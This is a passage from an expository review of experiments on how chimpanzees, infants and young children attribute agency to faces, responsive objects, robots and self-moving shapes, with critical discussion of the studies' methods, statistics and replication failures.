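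In the test trials, the chimpanzee could not win. A moving competitor set off when the chimpanzee did, but from closer to the prey, and reached it after about five seconds. A still competitor stood beside the prey, which fell over after five seconds without anything touching it. The prey then disappeared and the competitor stayed on the screen. Each chimpanzee had 240 of these trials over 20 sessions, mixed with an equal number in which the competitor left the prey alone and the chimpanzee could win.

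The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee showed any emotional response directed at the competitor, such as banging within 3 cm of the competitor's picture, pouting or coughing. Banging occurred in 84% of trials with a response. A second person who did not know what the study was about coded a fifth of the videos and mostly agreed with the original coding.

The chimpanzees responded significantly more often to monkeys than to shapes (p = 0.004). Individually, five of the six showed a significant difference, and the sixth narrowly missed significance. Whether the competitor moved had no significant effect across the group (p = 0.06), although it did for two individuals. No chimpanzee always responded to one kind of competitor and never to another.

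The experiment tested only six chimpanzees, and its result was very close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it doesn't show that movement is irrelevant. But trials with moving competitors lasted 30 seconds and trials with still ones only 20, so the chimpanzees had about ten more seconds to respond after losing to a moving competitor. The extra time may have produced some of the apparent effect of movement.

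The comparison between monkeys and shapes also has problems. The moving monkeys walked while the shapes glided, so the monkeys had biological motion as well. Even the "still" monkeys bobbed their heads slightly. Rapport Munro and colleagues did not count this as self-propulsion because the movement was small and continuous, but it may have made the monkeys look alive. The researchers suggest making the shapes hop or the monkeys glide. It would also be useful to test monkeys with motionless heads.

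The shapes' movement also gave little sign of purpose. They always took the same straight path to the prey, and never went to one target over another or around an obstacle. The experiment therefore tested self-propulsion alone, which is not enough for older infants to attribute a goal either. It did not test whether chimpanzees would respond to a cube that changed course to cut them off.

Learning is another possible explanation. All six chimpanzees had already lost prey to a virtual elephant and gorilla in an earlier experiment, so they may have learned that animal-shaped things on this screen take their food. The researchers argue against the idea that the chimpanzees came to associate the monkeys with frustration during the new experiment, because five of the six responded by the second session, which would be fast learning. But the learning would not have been so fast if it had started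 in the earlier experiment.

Their better argument comes from the trials in which the competitor left the prey alone. The chimpanzees responded emotionally to monkeys 24 times in these trials and to shapes only twice. Sometimes a chimpanzee went up to a monkey and banged on it before collecting the prey, which delayed its reward. The chimpanzee had not lost, so this can't be explained as an outburst at losing.

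Evidence from real life also suggests that appearance matters to chimpanzees. Rapport Munro and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call (2014), in which a human hand or a mechanical claw reached for one of two objects. When the objects swapped places, chimpanzees expected the hand, but not the claw, to reach for the same object as before. They could have learned this expectation too, because they had seen many hands take things but few claws do so.

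Kano and Call's result concerns what the hand will do next, which is closer to attributing a goal than banging on a screen is. Rapport Munro and colleagues define agents as things with mental states, but a chimpanzee could threaten a picture of a monkey because it looks like a rival, without supposing that the monkey wanted the pig. Other experiments suggest how to test this. Chimpanzees punish another chimpanzee differently when it has deliberately stolen their food than when it has not stolen it. If they also banged more on a virtual monkey that took the prey deliberately than on one that got it by accident, they would be responding to what the monkey seemed to be trying to do, not only to its shape.

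## Infants' responses to faces, eyes and responsive objects

Older infants follow gaze as well as look at eyes, so researchers can learn more from them than from newborns. Gaze following could still be only a learned habit. If infants are instead responding to signs of a mind, they should also look where a nonhuman object is facing when it shows those signs.

### A furry object with and without a face

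Johnson, Slaughter and Carey tested this with 83 twelve-month-olds in *Whose gaze will infants follow?* (1998). They used a dog-sized object covered in brown fake fur and shaped roughly like a four-legged animal. It had no separate limbs, but had a bulge at one end where a head might be. One version had a face on the bulge, with two eyes, a nose and two rounded ears. The other had a single black-rimmed hole above the bulge instead. Both versions contained a beeper and a light.

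Each infant watched an assistant greet the object and then faced it for a minute. In the responsive groups, the object turned to the assistant and beeped and flashed in reply, and afterwards it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when the infant moved. In the other groups, it stayed still and silent during the greeting, then beeped and flashed on a schedule copied from an infant in a responsive group. The amount of activity was therefore the same, but the object reacted within a second to about 90% of what infants did in the responsive groups and 14% in the others. A fifth group faced an unfamiliar adult, who answered them with words and winks.

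The object (or the adult) then turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps and stayed there for about eight seconds. This happened four times. Each infant's score was the number of looks to the side the object had turned to minus the number of looks to the other side, so an infant with no tendency to follow would score zero. The researchers excluded three infants, which left 80.

| What the infant faced | Infants | Mean score | Looked more to the matching side | Looked more to the other side |
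|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 15 | 1.62 | 10 | 2 |
| Responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 | 10 | 1 |
| Responsive object without a face | 20 | 1.35 | 14 | 4 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 | 8 | 0 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | 19 | −0.46 | 6 | 10 |

The first four scores were significantly above zero. Infants followed an object if it either had a face or had responded to them, even without the other feature. They followed the responsive object with a face about as much as they followed the adult. The object they did not follow had also beeped, flashed and turned by itself, so self-propulsion alone was not enough to make infants follow an object.

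A face and responsiveness together produced hardly more following than either did alone. If the two effects had added up, the object with both would have scored about 3 instead of 1.54. But this shortfall narrowly missed statistical significance, and in groups as small as 13, chance could easily hide a modest benefit from the second cue. The evidence that each cue works by itself is stronger.

The experiment can't show how much the eyes contributed, because the face also had a nose and ears. The "faceless" object had a dark-rimmed hole that lit up and might have looked like an eye, although infants did not follow the unresponsive version of this object. Infants also needed to know which end of the object was the front. They could have told this from the face, or from the way the responsive objects turned to the assistant during the greeting. Infants who met the unresponsive, faceless object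 had only the bulge and the hole to go by, so they may have failed to follow it because they could not tell where it was pointing.

Adults reacted to the four objects much as infants had. In *The Attribution of Intentionality to Novel Objects* (1997), Johnson showed each of 53 students one of the objects, while a confederate held the conversation that an infant would have started by babbling. The students then described and explained what they had seen. Some used mental terms, saying for example that the object was looking around or wanted to talk. The proportion who did so was 67% for the responsive object with a face, 83% for the object with only a face, 77% for the object that was only responsive, and 6% (one student) for the object that was neither responsive nor had a face.

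Johnson thought that the same mechanisms produce infants' gaze following and adults' descriptions. The two sets of results match closely, but only because the same one of the four objects failed with both infants and adults, and many mechanisms could produce that pattern. The students' descriptions are also poor evidence of what they believed, as with Heider and Simmel's viewers.

### Objects that respond to the infant

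Contingency is an unusual cue because it has no particular look or sound. An infant could detect it in beeps, flashes or movements, as long as they follow the infant's own actions. But many things that respond are not agents. A piano sounds when someone presses a key, and a person's reflection moves when the person does. *Contingency Is Not Enough* (Beier and Carey, 2013) cites John Watson's proposal that infants from about four months prefer things that respond to them often but not perfectly, and that this preference leads them towards social partners.

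In the 1998 experiment, people behind a curtain decided when the object should respond, and infants also saw it respond to the assistant. *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants* (Deligianni, Senju and colleagues, 2011) removed both complications. The researchers showed 36 eight-month-olds a screen with a faceless, colour-changing object in the middle. For half of the infants, an eye tracker made the object move and produce a sound within about a third of a second after they looked at it. Each of the others watched a recording of what one infant in the first group had seen, so they saw and heard the same things, but the object's behaviour did not depend on where they were looking.

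After several such responses, the object turned towards one of two other objects (the target) at the bottom of the screen. In the responsive group, 15 infants looked first at the target more often than at the other object, and only one did the reverse. In the recording group, 10 infants looked first at the target more often and 7 did the reverse. The responsive group also looked at the target significantly more often and for longer than the recording group did. But the difference in average scores for first looks was only marginal (p = 0.073), so the effect is less clear on the measure closest to an immediate reaction.

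The infants could not have learned to follow during the test, because the other objects stayed still while the central one turned and nothing rewarded a look in the right direction. Both groups spent about 55% of the time looking at the central object as it turned, so the responsive group did not simply watch the turn more closely. But the responsive group had seen more of the object's earlier movements, because it moved only when they were looking. This may have helped them work out which way the object faced, which they could tell only from a part that stuck out like a nose.

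Deligianni and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result. Infants may have treated the object as able to perceive, or they may have felt that it was addressing them, as they might when an adult makes eye contact or talks to them in a sing-song voice. Infants who felt addressed might have taken the object's turn as something like pointing, which they could follow without supposing that the object sees, just as people can follow a pointing arrow.

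### Watching someone else get a response

Earlier studies had found that infants would follow a faceless object after watching it "talk" with an experimenter. Many researchers took this as evidence that infants detect contingency in the same way whether an object responds to them or to someone else. Beier and Carey doubted this, because the experimenter in those studies always talked, smiled and watched for the reply. They kept the timing of the object's beeps and flashes the same and changed only what the experimenter did.

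One study tested 175 infants aged 12 to 13 months in groups of 25. Infants looked in the direction an object turned if it had previously answered an experimenter who spoke to it. They also did so after a clapping game in which the experimenter smiled at the object and it answered his claps, although this result was not significant when the same looks were scored in two other ways. Infants did not follow the object's turn if the experimenter had sat in silence while it beeped.

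In the most informative groups, he clapped two sticks together with a neutral expression. The object responded to the sticks exactly as it had responded to his hands, but the infants did not follow it. He had been looking down at the sticks, so the infants might have concluded that the object was not worth attention. Beier and Carey therefore repeated the experiment with the experimenter staring at the object throughout, and the infants still did not follow it.

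A test of 89 adults gave similar results with a green object that looked less like an animal. Eleven of the 19 who had watched the object converse with the experimenter described it in mental terms, compared with 2 of 17 who had watched it respond to clapping sticks and 2 of 17 who had watched it respond to a bundle of foam tubes wrapped in Christmas lights. The object's responses also mattered, because only 6 of 20 adults used mental terms when the experimenter talked to it and it never answered.

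The stick clapping involved neither smiling nor a familiar kind of exchange, so either or both could have made the difference. Infants may recognise particular routines, such as conversations and clapping games, and know that an agent usually takes the other part. Or they may judge more generally whether two parties seem to be enjoying each other's company. Beier and Carey point out that if the second account is right, a person who claps sticks while smiling and showing obvious delight at each reply should be enough for infants to treat the other party as an agent.

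They conclude that observed contingency and contingency with the infant's own actions engage different mechanisms. They cite an experiment in which 12-month-olds followed an animated object that had responded to their leg kicks, even though a kick, like the clap of a stick, is not a social overture. The argument is reasonable, but it compares separate experiments with different objects and procedures. An infant also has much better evidence of contingency when it can kick again and see what happens than when it watches somebody else for a minute.

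Infants can follow an eyeless object and also interpret its movement as having a goal. Beier and Carey cite studies in which infants who had watched an object converse with an experimenter took its movement across a stage to be directed at a goal, but 13-month-olds who had seen it fail to answer did not. Moving geometric shapes can also seem to have goals without conversing with anyone. Eyes are therefore one way for an infant to identify an agent, but they aren't necessary.

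### Robots that look at things

In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants* (2010), Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues seated 64 eighteen-month-olds opposite a humanoid metal robot, 50 cm tall, with two black-rimmed cameras where its eyes would be. One group watched the robot play with an adult for a little over a minute and a half. It touched its torso when she asked where its tummy was, copied her arm movements and made movements for her to copy. The adult then left, and the robot turned its head four times, each time towards one of two toys.

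In this group, 13 of the 16 infants looked at least once at the toy the robot had turned to. When the robot had made the same movements beside a motionless adult, 7 of 16 did so. The number was 9 when the adult had also moved, but out of step with the robot, and 3 when the robot had stayed still while the adult talked to it.

Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that infants use a robot's interactions to judge whether it can see. The trend across the groups was significant, and only the infants who had watched the robot play looked reliably more at the matching toy than at the other one. But the researchers report no direct comparisons between pairs of groups, and a difference of 13 versus 9 could easily be due to chance. The robot also raised and lowered its arms before two of the four turns in every group except the one where it had stayed still. This may have made the infants in those groups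 more alert, exaggerating their difference from the lowest group.

Few infants followed the still robot, even though it had something like eyes, whereas infants in the 1998 study followed an unresponsive furry object if it had a face. One possible reason is that the furry object had been beeping and flashing. Another is that the researchers counted looks differently. Meltzoff and colleagues required the infant to look at the toy itself, while Johnson and colleagues accepted any look to the correct side. A face may be enough to make infants look in roughly the right direction, but they may need a further reason to think there is something to find before they search for the exact target.

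In *The power of human gaze on infant learning* (Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues, 2013), 12-month-olds watched videos of a human or a robot looking at an object. The infants followed the gaze of both, but only the human's gaze improved their processing of the object. The review *Do the Eyes Have It?* (2021) describes a related experiment in which infants of the same age expected an object to appear where a human looked but not where a robot looked. Ten-month-olds showed no such expectation for either.

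In *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning?*, Okumura and colleagues found that 12-month-olds processed an object better when speech was added to a robot's gaze. Nonverbal sounds had no such effect, so the speech did more than make the infants more alert. Infants might have taken the speech as a sign that the robot was addressing them, or that this unfamiliar machine was enough like a person to be worth learning from.

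Infants still responded differently to humans and robots at 17 months in an experiment by Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), reported in *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*. The 32 infants watched a human or a humanoid robot look either at an object or away from it before acting on it. They looked at the object sooner when the human had looked at it first than when the human had looked away. The robot's gaze made no such difference, although eye contact from the robot held the infants' attention on its face as well as eye contact from the human did.

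Manzi and colleagues infer that infants accept the robot as a possible partner but do not see it as an agent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from how soon infants looked at an object. The researchers acknowledge a simpler possibility, that infants have not yet learned what a robot's glance predicts because they have seen thousands of human glances and almost none from robots. If so, infants who grow up around robots should come to use a robot's gaze more.

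### Following without attributing attention

The infants in all these experiments may have turned to look because they took the person or thing to be attending to something, an explanation psychologists call a rich reading. On a lean reading, turning to look is a reflex or a learned habit, and the infant needs no idea of attention. Newborns already follow gaze in a rudimentary way, which Beier and Spelke attribute to the same mechanism below the cortex that draws them to faces. Silverstein, Feng and colleagues report in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (2021) that newborns do this only when they can see the pupils move, so they may only be responding to motion.

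Infants could learn much of gaze following through reward. When a parent looks at the cat and the baby happens to look the same way, the sight of the cat rewards the baby for looking there. Johnson and colleagues mention an experiment that partly trained eight- to nine-month-olds to follow head turns, which they had not done spontaneously. Yukie Nagai and colleagues built a robot with a camera and a simple neural network, and corrected it whenever it failed to turn to the object that a person was looking at. The robot learned to follow the person's gaze without any notion of what the person wanted or saw.

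A robot learned to follow sideways glances before glances up and down, because faces looking left or right differed more in its camera images. Silverstein and colleagues tested whether infants do the same. They showed 40 twelve-month-olds a photograph of a face surrounded by four copies of an object, one above, one below and one on either side. The face looked at the infant for a second, then at one of the objects. Infants spent 34% of their object-looking time on the object the face was looking at when the gaze was horizontal and 18% when it was vertical, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When a single object appeared with no face, the infants looked at it readily in every position, so they had no trouble looking up or down.

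Six-month-olds followed neither kind of gaze, and 18-month-olds still followed only the horizontal kind. The results confirm that infants begin with horizontal gaze, but not that they later master vertical gaze as the robot did. Visibility could also explain the order. People's eyes show more white at the sides than above and below, so a sideways glance is probably easier to see, and even an infant who fully understood looking would need to see which way the eyes had moved. Silverstein and colleagues concede that evidence for learning can't rule out a richer understanding. Such evidence can only show that the behaviour can be explained without it.

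The 1998 result is harder for a lean account to explain. The infants had presumably never learned anything from a furry object, so they must have extended to it a habit they had acquired with people. Shape and movement were not the basis for this, because the infants ignored an object that had the same outline and turned in the same way. A defender of the lean reading can reply that the habit covers anything with a face and anything responsive. Johnson and colleagues accept that this describes their data, but object that it does not explain why infants would group the two together. Infants may do so from experience, since the people who most often lead a baby's eyes to something interesting have faces and respond when it babbles.

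### Whether eye contact has to come first

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely offer one rich theory, that infants follow gaze because they are ready to receive information from someone addressing them. In a 2008 experiment that supports this theory, Atsushi Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze only if she had first looked at them or spoken to them in the voice people use with babies. Deligianni and colleagues rely on this result when they liken an object's responsiveness to eye contact.

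Later experiments, reviewed by Silverstein and colleagues, make the theory less convincing. Six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after the adult shivered, which is not a way of addressing a baby. A larger study, better able to detect small effects, found that they followed gaze with no preceding signal. Infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu, where parents and infants interact face to face less often, also follow gaze. This could mean that the ability needs little experience of face-to-face interaction, although the researchers who tested these infants warned against concluding that it is present from birth.

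Eye contact was not sufficient either, because the six-month-olds in Silverstein's study did not follow the gaze of a face that had just looked straight at them. Those faces were photographs in which only the eyes changed, a weaker cue than a real head turning. Together, the results best fit the idea that eye contact helps by getting the infant's attention, as a shiver would. That idea fits less well with Deligianni's study, where eight-month-olds watched the responsive object and the recorded one equally closely as they turned but followed only the responsive one.

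### Whether eyes mean seeing

An infant who thinks that people see with their eyes should not look where someone turns if that person's eyes are covered. Moving the eyes and head separately is a poor way to test this. In one study that did so, infants followed a head that turned with its eyes shut more readily than eyes that moved in a still head. Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) object that a head facing one way and eyes pointing another give the infant contradictory directions. They prefer to have an adult turn her head the same way with her eyes open or closed. If infants follow only the movement of the head, closing the eyes should make no difference.

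By 12 months, infants respond differently when an adult's eyes are closed, but they still look where a blindfolded adult turns, according to *Role of Self-Experience*, a teaching page from I-LABS, the University of Washington institute where Meltzoff and Brooks work. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* reports that infants of 14 and 18 months do not follow a blindfolded adult, but do follow her if she wears the same band around her forehead. The 12-month-olds may have learned what happens when eyes close by closing their own, but few of them have worn a blindfold.

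In *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) gave 12-month-olds different experiences with blindfolds. Some infants found that a blindfold blocked their view. Others handled the blindfold but never had their view blocked, or tried one with a window cut in it. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards an object, the infants whose view had been blocked followed her turn significantly less than the others did. The control groups were just as familiar with the cloth, so its novelty can't explain the difference.

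The same researchers also misled some 18-month-olds about blindfolds by letting them try one that looked solid but was easy to see through. According to a University of Washington press release, only these infants then followed the gaze of a researcher wearing a blindfold. Brooks's explanation is that babies assume other people can see through whatever they can see through themselves. If the infants were responding automatically to turning heads, their experience with the trick blindfold would not have changed their response.

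These experiments all used people. An infant who looks where a furry object turns might think the object can see, or might only be using a habit that works well with people. Blindfolding the object would help show which explanation is right.

Infants also seem to expect people to look at objects. They follow an adult's gaze to a space they can't see behind a barrier. At 8 and 12 months, they look longer if removing the barrier reveals no object where the adult was looking. This rules out the possibility that they merely turn until they notice something, but they could still be responding this way because they have learned that gazes usually end at objects.

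In the most demanding test, reported in *Do 18-month-olds really attribute mental states to others?* (2011), Senju, Southgate and colleagues gave 18-month-olds either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. The infants then watched a woman put on the same kind of blindfold while a puppet took away an object. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked ahead to where she would search if she wrongly believed the object was still there.

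The two groups saw the same scene, so the woman's behaviour could not explain the difference. The infants also could not have learned a rule about how blindfolded people act, because they had never seen anyone, including themselves, wearing the blindfold. Infants at 18 months can therefore use what they know about their own seeing to predict what another person will do. This does not show that the eight-month-olds who followed a shape on a screen can do the same.

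## Infants' responses to self-starting and goal-directed movement

The blindfold experiments used people, whose faces and bodies already mark them as agents. Researchers can use circles and boxes, which have neither, to test how much infants infer from movement alone. Most of the experiments described here are habituation tests, in which infants repeatedly watch a shape or a hand do something that looks goal-directed and then see two different endings.

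### A jump over nothing

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a cartoon of two circles with a block between them. The small circle moved up to the block, went back, and then jumped over it to reach the large circle. The infants watched this until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the block and showed two endings. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

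The infants looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight path. If they had only memorised the movement, they should have done the reverse. Gergely and colleagues think the infants expected the small circle to reach the large one by the most efficient route, so the jump made sense only while the block was in the way. Inverse-planning models of adult judgement start from the same assumption of efficiency.

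A control group watched the same jump with the block behind the small circle, where it wasn't in the way. When the block disappeared, these infants looked about equally at the two endings. They had seen as much jumping as the other group, so a liking for jumps can't explain the result.

*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports a later experiment in which 12-month-olds again looked longer at an unnecessary detour than at a direct path. The data were about 324 times more likely if infants look longer at the detour than if they don't (the Bayes factor). But all 24 infants had seen the same opening film, so they could have looked longer partly because detours are more interesting to watch.

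The 1995 title borrows Dennett's term for treating something as if it had a mind. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), the same research group made a more modest claim. They argued that infants first explain actions by their outcomes alone, which the group called the teleological stance, and later extend these explanations to desires and beliefs. In their example, a chicken crosses the road either "to get to the other side," which mentions only an outcome, or because "it wanted to be on the other side," which mentions a desire. On this view, infants can see that the circle has a goal without crediting it with any mental state.

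### Hands, rods and switched toys

Amanda Woodward (1998) asked whether infants notice what a person is reaching for or only how the arm moves. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) describe her procedure, which many researchers have since copied, in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*. Infants watched a hand grasp one of two toys, such as a bear rather than a ball, until they lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. In some trials, the hand followed its old path to the other toy, while in others it took a new path to the original toy.

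Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy, even though its movement was familiar. They seemed to have remembered the reach as directed at the bear. Other nine-month-olds, who saw a rod about the size of an arm touch the toy, did not show this pattern.

Infants may respond this way because they know that hands belong to people and that people want things, or because they have seen hands take things thousands of times and rods hardly ever. The hand might also have drawn more attention to the toy, making a change of toy easier to notice. But infants did not respond to a new toy in the same way when a person touched the toy with the back of her hand, an unusual action that still involves a hand and repeated contact. Woodward therefore argues in a later review that neither contact nor attention readily explains the results.

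The rod did not look like an agent, and it did not clearly move by itself. It came from behind a curtain, so someone could have been holding the other end. The experiment therefore can't show how infants interpret an object that obviously starts moving on its own.

### Whether self-propulsion is enough

Premack, unlike Leslie, expected infants to see an intention in any object that changes its own motion. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) adapted Woodward's test for five-month-olds, using a box that moved by itself. The box repeatedly went to a cone rather than a cylinder. After the cone and cylinder swapped places, infants looked longer when the box went to the cylinder. They did not when the box had a long handle that ran out of sight, so someone might have been moving it.

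This seems to support Premack, but the box both started by itself and kept choosing one object over another. *Goal representation in the infant brain* lists such a choice, along with repeated action on the same object, among the cues infants may use to recognize that an action has a goal. The handle result shows that self-propulsion mattered in this experiment, but not that it would have been enough without the choice.

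Fields describes an experiment by Kamewari and colleagues (2005) in which infants aged six and a half months watched a person, a humanlike robot or a plain box move to a target. The infants looked longer when the person or the robot made an unnecessary detour, but not when the box did, so self-propulsion alone was not enough to produce this response. Fields concludes that a humanlike face is enough to indicate agency. However, a humanlike robot differs from a box in both face and body, so either could explain the result.

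Csibra (2008) then found that a box could produce the same expectation. Some infants of the same age saw it go round an obstacle by the same route every time, and they showed no surprise at a later detour, as in the earlier experiment. Others saw it take two equally short routes, and they looked longer when it made an unnecessary detour.

A box that always follows the same route could be running along a track. If it reaches the same place by two routes, only the destination stays constant, which is better evidence that the box is heading there. The variety might also have kept the infants more attentive, but attention alone doesn't explain why they would look longer at an inefficient path than an efficient one. Fields cites other studies in which infants as young as three months responded to this kind of variation.

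According to Fields, self-propulsion alone is still not enough at 18 months. It also seems unnecessary. In a 1999 experiment by Csibra and colleagues, the shape was already moving when it came into view, so infants could not see what had started it. Nine-month-olds still expected it to take an efficient path. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) contrasts this kind of reasoning about goals with theories in which infants rely on motion cues. The results favour Leslie over Premack, because an object that moves by itself has to do something more before infants treat it as having a goal.

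Older children may also pay little attention to how a movement starts. In *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* (Schlottmann, Cole and colleagues, 2013), three- to seven-year-olds watched a red square approach a green one, which then moved away. They chose between two pictures of Postman Pat, a children's television character, one in which he had kicked a football and one in which he was chasing a man. Children mostly chose the kick if the squares touched and the chase if they didn't. Children, especially the youngest, chose the chase more often when the squares crept like caterpillars.

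Schlottmann and colleagues also hid the moment when the green square started moving, so that the red one might have hit it out of sight. Children who were working out whether the green square had started by itself should then have been less sure about the chase. The researchers found no sign of this reasoning and suggest that children respond fairly automatically to certain arrangements of movement.

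### What infants expect to find inside

If Leslie is right that infants credit agents with an internal source of energy, they might also expect an agent to have something inside it. Setoh and colleagues (2013) tested this by showing eight-month-olds that various puppets were hollow. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022) explain in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* that infants looked longer at a hollow puppet if it had at least two of three features: fur, self-propelled movement and responsiveness to a person. When a furry puppet and a plain one both moved by themselves, infants looked longer at the hollow furry one, but they looked equally long at each when a hand moved both.

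Kominsky and colleagues gave two puppets animal-like coverings, one fur and one feathers, and varied only the source of movement. One puppet moved by itself, and an actor pushed the other around in a tray. Sixteen 10-month-olds then looked at the hollow self-moving puppet for an average of 33.8 seconds and at the other for 23.3 seconds.

The hollow inside probably accounts for only part of the 10.5-second difference. Before showing the inside of either puppet, the actor picked each one up and tilted it. Infants looked 6.8 seconds longer at the self-moving puppet during this step, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They may have been more interested in that puppet whatever the actor did with it.

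A collision had a different effect from a push in a tray. When one puppet hit another and set it moving, infants looked equally long at the two puppets when both turned out to be hollow. In another experiment, they looked longer at a hollow furry puppet that had been hit than at the hollow plain box that had hit it. Kominsky and colleagues conclude that 10-month-olds do not attribute the second object's movement to the collision. Yet the six-month-olds in Leslie and Keeble's experiment noticed when the pusher and the pushed object swapped roles. Infants may therefore recognise a push before they can use it to work out which objects move by themselves.

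Kominsky and colleagues also report a failed 2019 attempt to replicate the finding that newly hatched chicks prefer a self-propelled object. This weakens the evidence that the preference needs no visual experience.

Features such as fur can also change what infants infer about a cause they can't see. Kominsky and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of 7 to 10 months saw an object fly out from behind a screen. If the object looked inanimate, the infants expected to find a hand behind the screen. They didn't expect one if the object had fur, eyes and legs, presumably because it could have jumped out by itself.

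None of these results show what infants think is inside a puppet. Setoh and colleagues suggested that infants might expect something biological, or merely something that could power the movement. Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021) investigated what older children think in *There's something inside*. They told 92 four-year-olds that two puppets came from alien planets and that somebody had mixed up the puppets' X-rays. The children chose between pictures showing biological insides, clockwork or nothing.

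Twenty children chose "empty" for the puppet that moved by itself, compared with 31 for the one that a person moved, a barely significant difference. Across both puppets, they chose clockwork 74 times and biological insides 59 times, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that children expect a self-moving object to contain something but have no firm idea of what it is. But they were also unsure about an animal's insides. Only 45 chose biological insides for a sheep, and 24 said it was empty. Four-year-olds have also seen furry toys with motors, and infants know less about both toys and animals, so infants' expectations could be different.

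### The climber's eyes

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden circle with plastic eyes tried to climb a steep hill and twice slid back. On its third attempt, either a "helper" pushed it to the top or a "hinderer" pushed it to the bottom. Afterwards, 6- and 10-month-olds tended to reach for the helper. When an eyeless block that never moved by itself replaced the climber, infants chose the two pushers equally often.

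Scarf and colleagues (2012) proposed a simpler explanation for why infants preferred the helper. The climber bounced at the top after the helper had pushed it there, so infants might just have liked the character they associated with bouncing. In the researchers' version of the experiment, 10-month-olds preferred the hinderer when the climber bounced at the bottom instead.

However, the climbers in the two versions had different eyes. In the original, the pupils always pointed uphill. In the version by Scarf and colleagues, the pupils were loose and often fell, so the climber looked downhill. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) therefore showed both sets of films to infants aged 6 to 11 months. She also made two new ones to compare the effects of the eyes and the bouncing.

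| Film | Climber's pupils | Bounce after help | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed uphill | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New | Fixed uphill | No | 19 of 25 |
| New | Loose | Yes | 12 of 25 |

Infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill, with or without a bounce. In both new films, the climber slowed as it went up and sped up as it fell, so an adult would probably have seen it as struggling. Hamlin suggests that infants may learn more about a goal from gaze than from movement. But loose pupils that point downhill are evidence against the climber's apparent goal, so the films don't show how infants would respond to a climber without eyes, which Hamlin proposes testing. The difference between the two new films was also only just significant (p = 0.04).

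### The hill in 37 laboratories

Other researchers had trouble repeating the preference for helpers. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice and failed to replicate a related study in which a puppet struggled to open a box and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill show again with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

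ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that run infant experiments together, then organised a much larger test modelled on Hamlin's video version. According to *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and kept the data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the main version, 49.3% chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

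The laboratories excluded 44% of the infants, but Hamlin had also excluded more than a third of hers. In her 2015 experiments, 80% of the infants who saw the climber look uphill chose the helper. The laboratories' much larger sample makes it unlikely that infants have a preference anywhere near that strong in this procedure. Its results also undermine the finding about the climber's eyes, which depends on infants reliably preferring the helper when the eyes point uphill.

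Infants may still show some preference for helpers in other situations. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), infants looked more at a character who had helped with a ball. The researchers note that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and the ball version may produce a larger effect than the hill version. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) reports that some findings about infants replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples cannot fix every weakness in the methods.

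An infant can also understand what the climber wants without preferring the character that helps it. In the 2025 study of detours, 12-month-olds expected a character to take an efficient path to its goal, but a companion experiment with the same opening film found no evidence that infants understood helping as making another's task easier. The failed replications therefore give little reason to doubt the results with jumping circles and switched toys, which do not require infants to prefer anyone.

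### A claw that shuts the box

Adults are more likely to suspect an agent when something goes wrong. For example, they scold computers that fail but rarely praise ones that work. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, Hamlin and Baron (2014) tested whether six-month-olds have a similar bias, using a mechanical claw that infants do not normally treat as an agent.

Forty infants watched a toy horse try to open a clear box with a toy inside. Half saw a claw help the horse lift the lid, and half saw the claw push the lid shut. The infants then saw the same claw in Woodward's test, where it repeatedly grasped one of two toys before the toys swapped places. Of the 20 infants who had seen the claw shut the box, 16 looked longer when it grasped the other toy than when it took a new path to the original one, compared with 9 of the 20 who had seen it help.

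A second experiment tested whether the slamming lid alone might have drawn infants' attention. Another claw replaced the horse, so the outcome was not bad for any obvious agent. This time, 11 of 20 infants looked longer at the new toy after the claw had shut the box, and 9 of 20 did so after the claw had opened it. Hamlin and Baron conclude that the harm to the horse, not the movement of the lid, had made the claw seem like an agent.

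This conclusion depends on the difference between the two experiments, which was not significant (p = 0.09). The researchers also added four infants to each group in the first experiment after seeing promising results from the first 16. They disclosed this, but it increases the risk of a false positive. The box events came from the same show for which Salvadori and colleagues could not replicate the earlier results. That replication measured whom infants preferred, but its failure still makes it less certain that infants see shutting the box as bad.

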